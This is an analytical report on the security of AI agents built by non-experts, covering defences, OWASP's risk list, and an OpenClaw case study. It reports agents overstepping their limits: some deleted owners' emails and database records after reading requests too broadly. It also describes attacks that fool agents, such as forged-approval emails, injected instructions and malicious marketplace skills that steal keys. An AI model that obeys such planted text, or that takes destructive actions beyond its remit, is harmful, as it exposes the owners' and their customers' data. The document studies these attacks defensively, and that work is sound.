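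Setup still stops some people from using an agent. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed posts by OpenClaw users and found that reports of useful work came from people who had finished setup, while others were still describing the difficulty of getting that far. Those who succeeded credited help prepared by others, such as a documented command or a hosting company that simplified installation. Setup may therefore have kept some beginners from deploying an agent, but each new hosting offer makes this less likely. The study counts posts, so a few frequent posters could account for many of them.

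Figures on the use of agents are much higher, but they don't measure how many people build them. In April 2026, 37% of respondents to a Stack Overflow survey said they used agents at work every day, up from 14% in its 2025 survey. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports daily use by 50% of senior executives and 40% of developers. The 14% figure comes from the site's annual survey and the 37% figure from a shorter "pulse" survey, so part of the increase could come from a change in who answered. Our World in Data, which publishes figures from the annual survey, warns that its respondents aren't a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see it.

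The line between using and building an agent isn't sharp either. An executive who opens an assistant that her company has configured has made none of the nine security decisions. If she installs OpenClaw on her own laptop and connects her email, she has made several of them and counts as a builder, although she might describe both as "using an agent". Survey questions about use alone can't distinguish these cases.

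To test premise 2 properly, researchers would need to take a random sample of running agents, find who configured each one, and ask what that person had learned about security, at work or elsewhere. Existing studies record programming experience, occupation and education, which are poor measures of security knowledge.

### One company's agents, counted four ways

Even if every builder's training were known, the share of new builders would depend on what is counted. In an invented example, a company's employees created 1,000 agents last year. New builders made 800 of them, and people with security training or experience made the other 200. Most of the new builders' agents were experiments that their owners soon gave up, so only 80 are still in regular use, compared with 120 of the trained builders' agents. The company gives its trained staff most of the work that involves customer or personnel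 records.

| What the company counts | Made by new builders | Made by trained builders | New builders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents created | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Agents in regular use | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Agents in regular use with access to sensitive data | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| All agents with access to sensitive data, including abandoned ones | 110 | 100 | 52% |

A security vendor could truthfully say that new builders make 80% of the company's agents, and the head of the software department could truthfully say that they make 10% of the agents that matter. The last row adds agents that nobody uses any more but whose credentials still work. In the example there are 110 of these, 100 of them made by new builders, who may not have known to cancel an agent's access when they stopped using it. An abandoned agent is dangerous if something, such as an incoming email, can still trigger it,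 or if someone could steal its credentials.

Nokod's four-to-one ratio compares numbers of people, so it doesn't correspond to any row. One employee can create fifty agents, while another can count as a business builder after automating a single spreadsheet.

Other assumptions would raise or lower the third row. Pan and colleagues found that professionally built agents often retrieve confidential data, which suggests that trained builders, or at least engineers, may account for much of the access to such data. But business staff often build tools for their own work, and those in personnel or accounts departments work with sensitive records all day. If they connect an agent to their own accounts, the agent may be able to see all of those records.

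Premise 2 is therefore probably true in a modest form. People who can't program do build agents, and although the four-to-one ratio is unreliable, it would have to be very far off for business builders to be rare in large companies. The stronger claim, that new builders are responsible for most of the agents that could do serious damage, has much less support. The difference matters for policy because if new builders' agents were mostly abandoned experiments, cancelling old credentials might prevent more harm than teaching their owners to write safer agents.

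## Which safety norms for agents are settled

The rule "cancel the credentials of an agent you no longer use" is easy to teach and meets all three conditions of a settled norm. Security specialists agree on it, an owner can check it by reviewing her active keys, and its effect is known, because a cancelled key no longer grants access. Premise 3 assumes that there are enough rules like this to make an agent safe, and therefore that a new builder's main problem is that she hasn't learned them.

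A rule that fails one of the conditions can still be good advice, but teaching it would help builders less, because a builder who has learned it may not know what to do or whether she has done it.

### Rules inherited from computer security

Many of the rules are older than language models. In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for secure systems, including least privilege. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that builders should apply these principles to agents too.

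A login on the control page of the shop's agent meets all three conditions. The login stops strangers from instructing the agent directly, and the owner can test it by opening the page in a browser where she hasn't signed in. Identifying the customers who write in is harder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a customer-service chatbot ask customers to log in before it starts a return, but a small shop that answers questions by email may have no customer accounts.

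The rule for secrets is to keep passwords and keys out of the text the model works from and out of files that other people can read. The owner can search the agent's instructions and settings for them. If the model never receives a key, it can't put that key in a reply. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes what can happen when this rule is broken. A programming agent passes a powerful key to a second agent along with a task, and an attacker gets the second agent to delete a private code repository or make it public. But storing a key safely doesn't limit what the agent can do with it, because the agent's tools still use the key whenever the model calls them.

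Isolation is also agreed on, and someone can check it by asking the agent to open a file outside its folder and seeing whether this fails. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxing for every agent, along with safer versions of ordinary commands. For example, the standard command for finding files can also run programs on them, so they would give the agent a tool that only searches. A sandbox doesn't stop the hostile email, because that attack uses only the access the agent needs for its job.

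Two rules about updates can conflict. Specialists agree that builders should fix known flaws, and a version number shows whether an agent has the fix. But Sotiropoulos also tells builders to pin outside components, which means staying on a chosen release so that a tampered one isn't installed automatically. Experts can follow both rules by reviewing each release before installing it, but the shop owner can't review code. She is probably better off installing a well-known framework's security fixes at once and pinning a skill from an unknown author, though she couldn't work this out from either rule alone.

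### Least privilege when the task is open-ended

According to Zhang and colleagues, least privilege also means that a program should lose any extra right as soon as it completes the action that required it. The shop's owner can easily follow part of this rule by giving the agent a read-only credential for orders and checking that the agent can't delete a test order.

Deciding which orders the agent should be able to read is harder. Over a month it may need any of them, but to answer a single email it needs only one, or none if the customer is asking about opening hours. In a shop with 5,000 orders, a credential for the whole database gives the agent access to at least 4,999 orders it doesn't need for that email, including the one the attacker wants.

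To close this gap, something has to decide for each email which order the agent may see. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed, hand-written access rules soon become inadequate because an agent's plans change as it learns new facts. One customer may ask about a gift that her sister ordered, while another has forgotten her order number and wants the agent to search by name. The agent can't tell what access a request needs until it has read the email, and by then any hostile text is already in its context.

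Zhang and colleagues propose AgentSandbox, a system that gives each task to a temporary agent, which receives only the data that a separate component lets through. This component adjusts its policy based on how earlier tasks went. The researchers report that the system stayed useful in their tests and substantially reduced privacy risks. Adjusting the policy makes least privilege fit changing tasks better, but it makes the rule harder to check. Anyone can use a test order to confirm that a credential is read-only, but showing that a learned policy released no more data than necessary would take much more work. The researchers put fixed rules around the learned part in case it makes mistakes.

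### Restricting an agent that has read a stranger's text

"Resist prompt injection" is the rule most specific to agents, but it doesn't include a method. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make it concrete by requiring that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a harmful action. They assume that an attacker may fool the model, so they restrict what the software around it can do. They describe six design patterns, each of which still leaves the attacker some influence.

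| Pattern | Restriction | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Make the model pick the wrong action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of actions before reading outside text | Change details, such as the wording of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
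| Dual model | One model uses tools but never reads outside text, and another reads it but has no tools | Corrupt what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before anything reads the outside text | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

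The second pattern would not stop the attacker from getting the address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply it to an email assistant that takes its instructions from its owner, so the assistant can make a plan before it opens any email. In the shop, the request itself comes from a stranger. The owner could fix one plan for every message, to look up an order and reply to the sender. This would prevent an injection from adding steps, such as writing to every customer, but the hostile email needs only a lookup and a reply.

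The action selector works better. Suppose the owner's list has four actions: send the delivery status, send the returns policy, send the opening hours, and pass the message to her. The model reads the email and outputs one of these, along with any order number. Ordinary software then looks up the order, puts the delivery status into a template and sends it to the email address stored with the order, no matter who sent the original email. The model never receives the order details and doesn't write any of the reply.

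The hostile email may still fool this model. At worst, the model picks "send the delivery status" with another customer's order number, and that customer gets an unrequested message about her own parcel. The attacker gets nothing, because the software sends the message to the customer's stored address. If it replied to the sender instead, anyone with an order number could find out where the parcel was.

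This makes the agent less useful. It has to pass on the customer who has forgotten her order number and wants to change her address, along with anyone whose question the owner didn't foresee. A customer who has lost access to her old email account never sees the reply. The agent is now much like the workflow that the owner could have used instead, except that a model sorts the mail. This tradeoff may be worthwhile if most customers only want to know where their parcels are, but it would be a poor one for an assistant that people use because it can handle unexpected requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that such general-purpose agents can be reliably secure with current kinds of language models.

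A programmer can check this pattern by reading the code to see whether the model ever receives an order record. The pattern's effect follows from how the software is built, but the researchers support their patterns by analysing ten applications on paper, without attacking running systems. They also say that no single pattern is likely to be enough, so a builder has to choose a combination herself and recognise which text is untrusted.

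### Whether anyone can prevent prompt injection

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal for more autonomous agents. In one of their examples, an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The right response depends on whether the approval is real. A defence that makes the agent ignore everything outsiders write will also make it ignore real approvals.

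They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its context. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and under what conditions it may be shared. An attacker can lie about any of these to request an action that would be right if the lie were true.

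Their main argument compares two situations that look the same to the agent. Suppose a customer of the shop writes from a new email account, gives her order number and asks the agent to send her parcel to her new home. A thief who has found the order number could write exactly the same email. An agent that agrees to 95% of such requests from customers must therefore also agree to 95% of them from thieves. More generally, if the agent agrees with probability *p*, it wrongly refuses the customer with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly obeys the thief with probability *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

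The argument applies only when the agent has no evidence to tell the cases apart when it decides, and the attacker can imitate the honest case without contradicting anything the agent has verified. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their proof doesn't establish that such a pair of cases always exists, because this depends on what the agent can verify. They predict that these pairs will become more common as agents gain autonomy. The proof also doesn't account for how often each case occurs or how much harm a mistake causes. If a thousand customers change their address for every thief who tries to change one, a shop that sells mugs might accept the risk, but a bank shouldn't.

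The experiments show that agents are easy to deceive in this way. The researchers gave an email assistant instructions that did not authorise it to send anything. Another model, which knew the assistant's general instructions, then wrote emails to make it send a message anyway. The attacking model had three runs of up to 15 attempts for each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for emails that nobody had refined. The successful emails most often contained false evidence that the user had already agreed. The best ones also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. An attacker who makes so many attempts is unusually persistent, but the first email worked 61.4% of the time. Newer models may do better, which would change these rates but not the argument about indistinguishable cases.

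The researchers also tested whether two of Meta's prompt-injection filters could tell emails that claimed authority from neutral ones. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Meta trained them to find planted commands, so the result is little evidence of how well they do that. But a builder who installs such a filter shouldn't expect it to catch false claims.

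One reply to the impossibility argument is that an agent can run more checks. The shop's software could email a confirmation link to the address stored with the order. The thief can't open it, so the two cases no longer look alike. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian agree that such checks help and that defences aren't futile, but say each check covers only some of the claims an attacker could make. A customer who has lost access to her old email account would also fail this check.

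A second reply follows from the design patterns. With the action selector, the agent can't change a delivery address, so it can't obey the thief. The argument's only remaining objection is that the honest customer has to wait for the owner. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian believe that strict isolation will make many future tasks impossible, while Beurer-Kellner and colleagues believe that restricted agents can do useful work now. These views are compatible, and which one matters more to a builder depends on how much her agent must do in response to strangers' requests.

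Clear instructions also help somewhat. In one experiment, a colleague's email contained one authorised request and one unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34%. When the user had said that outside messages needed her approval, the rates fell to 12% and 0%. A shop owner could add such an instruction in a minute, but its effect depends on the model, and nobody in this experiment was trying to get around it.

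### Human approval

Both Sotiropoulos and Beurer-Kellner et al. recommend that a person approve sensitive actions, but it isn't obvious which actions are sensitive. Beurer-Kellner et al. point out that even if an agent can email only people in its own company without approval, an attacker could use it to ask a colleague to ignore a security alert.

It is also hard to check whether approval has worked. A log can show that the owner clicked "approve" but not that she read the message. If forty emails arrive in an evening, she has to read forty replies. The reply to the hostile email is polite, accurate and addressed to somebody who asked about an order, so she would notice the problem only if she compared the sender with the order every time. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions, and that an attacker can hide information in characters a reader can't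 see.

The owner could review only unusual messages, such as replies to an address that doesn't match the order. She would need a rule for what counts as unusual, and the software could then use that rule to block those replies.

### OWASP's list of risks

OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes security guidance, released a list of the ten main risks for applications built on agents in December 2025. More than 100 researchers, practitioners, companies that use agents and technology vendors contributed to it over more than a year. According to Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the public draft received thousands of comments, and the review board included experts from the Alan Turing Institute, NIST, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Because so many people were involved, the list is good evidence that specialists broadly agree on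 what can go wrong. Some contributors sell protection for agents and benefit if the risks look serious, but others, such as Microsoft, sell the agents.

The ten risks are hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, compromised outside components, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust, and rogue agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list as built from real incidents, which is true of much of it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an incident or a demonstrated attack for six of the risks, including an attack that got Microsoft's Copilot to disclose data through email. They name none for cascading failures, insecure messages between agents, or misplaced human trust, so the evidence for these is weaker.

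In his slides, Sotiropoulos advises builders to run an agent in a sandbox, limit its tools, require approval for individual actions and use keys that work for only one workflow. He also tells them to check what enters the agent's memory, log everything and regularly have testers attack the agent. He warns against giving agents "broad privileges" or trusting instructions from users or other agents.

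The shop owner can't follow the last rule literally, because her agent has to act on what customers ask. She also has to decide how broad is too broad, and what behaviour is unusual enough to investigate. The list is more useful to a security team, which can turn it into specific rules for its own systems. Keren Katz, who helps lead the work on the list, says in OWASP's announcement that protecting a company from attacks on agents takes "strong security intuition" and a deep understanding of how agents work. If she is right, a new builder can't close the competence gap just by reading the list.

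### Testing agents and publishing the results

Few people would object to testing an agent before release, but it is less clear which tests are enough. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of threats to agents. It looks closely at 22 that carried out attacks and published materials, and at 11 standard sets of tests. Most of this work attacks single agents through prompts, memory or tools. Less of it covers attacks that unfold over a long time or exploit the relationship between people and agents. The studies also measure success differently, and few test defences against attackers who adapt to them. The paper limits these conclusions to the studies it selected.

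Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's results show why adaptation matters. The same assistant failed in only 0.67% of cases when tested with unrefined emails, but would look almost defenceless in a test with refined ones. A builder's statement that an agent was tested before release therefore means little unless the builder also says how hard the testers tried to make it fail.

Companies that sell agents seldom publish this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents, as of the end of 2025. It includes only products that people can use without software engineering skills, which rules out frameworks such as LangChain. Thirteen of the 30 are business platforms such as Copilot Studio, which employees use to build their own agents, so the index covers many products that new builders are likely to choose.

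The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56%, compared with 92 of the 1,110 entries on other subjects, or about 8%. Only four of the 30 agents had published safety evaluations of their own. Twenty-five had no disclosed internal safety results and 23 had no disclosed third-party tests, according to Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency*.

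The companies may have run tests despite these gaps. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and wrote "None found" when they found no evidence, keeping "None" for confirmed absence. A company may keep its results private to avoid helping attackers or embarrassing itself. The index also leaves out tests of the underlying model, so a company that has published thorough model tests can still have an empty entry for its agent. In Biometric Update, Staufer criticises developers who rely on model tests and disclose little about the agents built on top. His objection is reasonable, because testing the model alone can't show what happens once someone connects it to an inbox and a database of orders.

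The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. About 23% replied, with substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Companies could easily have replied with any good results they had, so silence makes it slightly more likely that a company had none, though some probably just ignored the email. The index is much stronger evidence that outsiders can't check whether most of these agents were tested, so a shop owner choosing between two products would have little information about which is safer.

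### Settled, hard to check and unsettled

The table sorts the rules as they apply to the shop's agent.

| Status | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Put a login on the control page | The owner can test it, and it keeps strangers out |
| Settled | Keep keys out of the model's text, and cancel unused ones | A search or a list of active keys shows whether she has |
| Settled | Give the agent a read-only credential for orders | A test order shows whether the agent can delete anything |
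| Settled | Run the agent in a sandbox | Its limits are testable, though it doesn't stop the hostile email |
| Settled | Install fixes for known flaws | The version number shows whether she has |
| Agreed but hard to check | Give the agent only the data each email requires | The need becomes clear only after the agent has read the email |
| Agreed but hard to check | Have a person approve consequential actions | A log can't show whether she read them |
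| Agreed but hard to check | Test the agent before release | The result depends on how hard the testers try |
| Unsettled | Resist prompt injection | Specialists disagree about the method and how much usefulness to give up |
| Unsettled | Publish safety results | Most companies in the index don't, and they have no common standard |

Premise 3 holds for the first group, which is worth teaching. But an owner who followed all five settled rules would still disclose a customer's address to the sender of the hostile email. She could prevent this by having the software send order details only to the email address stored with the order, and she could test it by writing to the shop from a second email account. A general list is unlikely to include this rule, because it depends on what the shop sends and to whom, so she would have to think of it herself.

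## OpenClaw: what happened when an agent with broad access spread to the public

One of the few settled rules for agents is that the control page should require a login, yet internet scans in early 2026 found tens of thousands of exposed OpenClaw instances. Many of the people who installed OpenClaw had no technical background. But it also had flaws in its code, and strangers published harmful skills for it, so better-informed users could have prevented only some of its failures.

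### From weekend project to mass use

OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer or a rented server, and the owner directs it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. Its central component, the gateway, sends these messages to a language model the owner chooses and passes the model's requests to tools. It also provides the control page. The tools can open files, run commands, operate a web browser and use any account the owner connects. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) report in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that tools outside a sandbox have full access to the machine's files and programs.

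Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw two days later. It then gained 60,000 stars on GitHub within four days, according to *ASTELD*, and by 3 March it had 250,829, more than any other software project. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives more than 360,000 for May but ranks it sixth on GitHub, probably because that ranking includes collections of tutorials and links. Stars measure interest more than use, but *ASTELD* cites over three million monthly users in late April.

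*ASTELD* attributes this growth partly to the messaging apps, which let people without programming knowledge use an agent through a program they already had. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports that users called it "AI with hands". Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, explains in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that installing it took little more than an old laptop or a cheap rented server and an account with a model provider. Cruz adds that online influencers recommended rented servers even while warning that the agent had no guardrails. The installer also displayed warnings, and Steinberger wrote, "Most non-techies should not install this." Ullrich (2026), in *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)*, instead argues that the tool went viral mainly because of its security oversights. These may explain why security researchers paid attention to it,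 but they gave people little reason to install it.

Companies soon made installation easier still. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists five commercial versions, including a desktop edition from the AI company Zhipu and a hosted one that its competitor MiniMax promises will be ready in ten seconds. In China, crowds attended installation events outside the headquarters of the technology company Tencent, according to press reports cited in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes non-technical people as a growing part of OpenClaw's community but gives no number.

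Steinberger joined OpenAI in mid-February 2026, and the project announced that a foundation would take charge of it. *ASTELD* reports that the code had more than 1,800 contributors by late April.

### Counting exposed control pages

Several security companies scanned the internet for OpenClaw's control page. Censys's *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that exposed instances rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* gives two counts by SecurityScorecard from early February, and the press article *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* gives a third. In late March, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks searched Censys's records during an interview and found "almost half a million" instances, according to Claw Times. CyberDesserts, a security blog, used the same search engine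 on 31 March and found 63,070.

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Pages titled with one of the agent's two earlier names | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Different instances seen over 13 days of daily scans | More than 30,000 |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | Internet addresses with a control page | 28,663 |
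| Early February | SecurityScorecard | Instances recognised by the page's icon | 40,214 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | Exposed instances | More than 135,000 |
| Late March | Maor, using Censys | Internet-facing instances | Almost 500,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, using Censys | Instances on four ports that Censys had just scanned | 63,070 |

Differences in counting methods could explain much of the apparent steep rise and later collapse in the number of instances. SecurityScorecard first searched by page title and found 24,034 instances. By the end of the same investigation, it was searching by the page's icon and had found 40,214, although some of the increase was real growth. These instances shared 28,663 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, because one address can host several. Censys searched only for the two old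 names, so it would have missed any page that already used the new one. Bitsight's total includes instances that may have been online for a single day.

The last two counts are the hardest to reconcile. If both measured the same thing, about 87% of exposed instances disappeared within roughly a week, so different search terms are a more likely explanation. CyberDesserts published its query, which returns only instances that Censys had identified as OpenClaw and scanned since 30 March. Without Maor's query, it is impossible to tell whether his result also included old records or other kinds of pages. A public list described in AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* contains 250,586 instances, which matches none of the other totals.

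CyberDesserts compares its own figure with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks, partly because of public warnings. It argues that the two companies use similar methods, but in early February SecurityScorecard found almost twice as many instances as Censys had a few days before, so part of the fall could be a difference between scanners. CyberDesserts also points out that closing the page to the internet does not change the agent's access to the owner's files and accounts. Cruz's daily scans come closest to measuring a real trend, because his team kept the method the same. They recorded an increase of 177% between 27 and 28 January.

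SecurityScorecard also classed 12,812 instances as open to remote takeover, which means that an attacker could run programs on the machine. This is 32% of the instances, which is the best comparison because both numbers count instances. It is also 45% of the addresses, or 55% of the 23,505 instances with an active control page. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% of deployments were vulnerable. That figure may include other weaknesses, since 12,812 is 63% of about 20,300, which matches none of the published totals. For late March, *ASTELD* cites more than 15,000 instances open to takeover and a total of 500,000, or about 3%.

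An exposed page may still have a working login, and most of the pages Censys found on 31 January required a token. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) cites scans that found over 900 gateways without authentication, a small fraction of any total in the table. Those gateways leaked keys and conversation histories.

### Whether the page was open by default

Techzine repeats SecurityScorecard's claim that OpenClaw by default accepted connections from the whole network, including the internet. Censys and *ASTELD* report that it accepted connections only from the machine it ran on unless someone changed the setting. If SecurityScorecard is right, the maker is responsible for the exposure. If Censys and *ASTELD* are right, the owners are mostly responsible.

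OpenClaw's documentation supports Censys's account of the default setting on ordinary computers. According to *Network exposure*, the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine by default. An undated revision of OpenClaw's *docs* gives the same default and tells owners not to open the page to the internet. Censys described this default on 31 January, so the project did not introduce it in response to the February reports.

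SecurityScorecard's claim does fit containers, which package a program with everything it needs and are common on rented servers. Inside a container, the gateway listens to the whole network. OpenClaw's *Security* calls this exception deliberate. Whether strangers can reach the page then depends on how the owner or her hosting company has connected the container to the internet. These documents describe the current version, so January's containers may have behaved differently. In May, the project extended the container rule to servers run by the hosting company Fly, according to OpenClaw's release notes.

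Cruz describes how people came to open the page on other machines. The installer let owners choose where the gateway should listen, and those who wanted to reach the assistant from elsewhere had a reason to choose the wider setting. OpenClaw then refused the insecure connection, but its error message included a setting that would relax the check. Other owners put a reverse proxy, a program that forwards outside traffic, in front of the gateway. OpenClaw treated the forwarded connections as local and therefore trusted. Cruz infers the owners' motives from the installations his team observed, but his account is plausible because owners were solving obvious problems and couldn't see that each fix created a new one.

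Owners or hosting companies therefore exposed ordinary machines through the settings they chose, while the maker's default probably contributed to exposure in containers. Hosting companies may have played a large part. SecurityScorecard found 45% of instances on Alibaba Cloud, and a ready-made server image with the wider setting would have exposed every customer who used it. Censys found at least 30% there but warned that its view of the internet may exaggerate the share.

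### The login that became mandatory

Before late January, an owner could set up the gateway without a login. The first version under the name OpenClaw required a token or password, according to release notes that Cruz quotes. The only exception was for people who identified themselves through Tailscale, a private-network service.

The scans provide little evidence about the effect of this change. Most of the pages that Censys found required a token, but its search matched only the two old names. Most of these instances were therefore probably older versions, whose owners already had a login before the new version required one. In early February, 78% of exposed instances still ran versions with the old names, according to SecurityScorecard data cited by HEAL Security, so the change had reached at most 22% of them. Cruz's team saw the number of Moltbot instances increase after the project had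 dropped that name. CyberDesserts' query for 31 March did not test whether pages were accessible without a login. Measuring the effect would require counting the instances accessible without a login before and after the release.

Requiring a password also did little if the password was weak. Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a". The gateway now rejects blank passwords and the examples in its documentation, and its security check warns about passwords shorter than 24 characters. The gateway also rejects connections through a reverse proxy on the same machine unless the owner has registered the proxy. The documentation still mentions a mode without authentication, so an owner can apparently turn off the login for local use, but the gateway will not start without a login if it is set to accept connections from other machines.

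### 470 reported flaws

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 security advisories (published reports of flaws) that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Researchers filed 73 by 16 February and another 150 in the last twelve days of February, while developers were still fixing the first ones. They filed the other 247 in March and early April.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
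|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 26% |
| Connections to messaging apps | 119 | 25% |
| Filter for permitted commands | 77 | 16% |
| Handover of tool requests | 69 | 15% |
| Sandbox | 39 | 8% |
| Skills and other add-ons | 28 | 6% |
| Text the model works from | 11 | 2% |
| Other parts | 6 | 1% |

One common flaw let a stranger pass as someone the owner trusted. Owners can list the people whose messages the agent should obey. On Nextcloud Talk, a workplace chat service, OpenClaw accepted a match with either the sender's permanent ID or their display name, which users can change at will. If the owner had listed "alice", anyone who took that name could give the agent orders. The developers had treated matching by name as a convenience, and their automatic tests confirmed that it worked. Thirteen advisories describe the same mistake on Telegram, Discord, iMessage and other services. Suwansathit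 and colleagues blame the design, which gave each connection its own identity check instead of a shared one. They closely examined only 35 of the 119 advisories about messaging apps, so the other 84 may have different causes.

An owner who had carefully restricted access on Nextcloud Talk was therefore still exposed. On Telegram she could have avoided the flaw by listing permanent account numbers, but only if she knew that OpenClaw treated names as proof of identity.

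Other flaws weakened the login. Before version 2026.2.2, the gateway could skip its check of a visitor's device if the visitor supplied any token, even an invalid one, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026). GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) describes a password for incoming iMessage traffic that stopped working when the gateway was behind a reverse proxy. Until late April, strangers could read some of the control page's settings without a token, even with the login on, according to OSV's *GHSA-93rg-2xm5-2p9v* (2026).

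The best-known flaw also affected owners who had never exposed their agent to the internet. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that a malicious website could steal the owner's token and take over the agent after one click. Techzine adds that this worked even when the gateway accepted connections only from its own machine. Counts of exposed pages therefore don't show how many people were at risk from this flaw. The project fixed it in version 2026.1.29, shortly before SecurityWeek made it public on 3 February.

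The number of advisories depends on how many people look for flaws and what they count as a flaw. *ASTELD* cites public trackers that listed just over 100 advisories by April. An advisory reports a weakness and doesn't show that anyone has exploited it. The 11 advisories on the model's text are a poor guide to how common prompt injection is, because prompt injection can work without any faulty code to report.

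### Malicious skills

OpenClaw's owners can install skills from ClawHub, an online marketplace. Anyone with a GitHub account can publish there, according to *VeriGrey* (2026). *ASTELD* reports that in early 2026 the account only had to be a week old. Suwansathit and colleagues found that an installed skill's instructions carry the same weight as the owner's own, and nothing verified that a skill was unaltered.

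In February, an audit by the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%, according to *ASTELD*. Later reports raised the total to 1,184. The marketplace was also growing, so the malicious share did not necessarily rise with the total. By April it held over 40,000 skills, and 1,184 would be about 3% of 40,000. Neither percentage measures how many people installed a malicious skill.

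Many of these skills deceived the owner. A skill called "yahoofinance" was presented as a tool for retrieving stock prices, but it didn't retrieve any. Its instructions led the agent to tell the owner to first install another program, which was malware. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the owner ran this program herself, so OpenClaw's command filter never checked it. Other skills displayed false error messages or imitated an Apple software update. One that looked like a weather assistant stole the owner's keys.

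Popular skills were not reliably safe either. *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" and found that it secretly sent data to an outside server. Someone had pushed it to the top of the listing. *VeriGrey* reports that the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub lets the agent find and add other skills by itself, so some owners may never see the listing.

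A well-informed owner would probably have refused to install an unknown program just to look up stock prices. She would have had more trouble judging the weather assistant, which seemed to work. Automatic scanners often disagree about which skills are harmful. Since a test release at the end of March, OpenClaw has blocked an installation by default if its own scan finds dangerous code, according to its release notes.

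### The Moltbook leak

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents, many of them copies of OpenClaw, post and message one another. It opened in late January 2026. Within days, a misconfigured database exposed the records of more than 32,000 registered agents, including keys, verification codes and private messages, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*.

Moltbook's builder, not the agents' owners, chose the faulty setting. An owner could have secured her own machine correctly and still lost whatever her agent had given to Moltbook. She could only have kept her agent off the site, or cancelled the keys once she heard of the leak. The 32,000 may not all have been agents. *Undercover on Moltbook*, from the security company Tenable, reports that people could pose as bots and that there was no easy way to tell. Tenable's researcher also asked the site's agents for information about their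 computers and got some, but had little success overall.

### Mistakes by the model

In other cases the software worked as designed, but the model did something its owner didn't want. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that took a request to organise old emails as permission to delete many of them, and another that treated ordinary database records as "expired" and deleted them. They do not name the people affected, but an AI safety researcher has publicly reported a similar loss of email. OpenClaw was also vulnerable to prompt injection. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre, the researcher Matvey Kukuy sent an email containing planted instructions to an OpenClaw instance, which acted on them at once.

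The model affects how often this happens. Wang, Gao and colleagues tested OpenClaw with different models against 205 attacks in 13 categories. None of the attempts to send data out succeeded with GPT-5.4-Mini, while 20% did with Kimi K2.5. The categories averaged 16 tests each, so the 20% may represent only a few cases. The software around the model also mattered. With Kimi K2.5, attempts to spread to other machines on the network succeeded 8% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% in KimiClaw, a commercial version.

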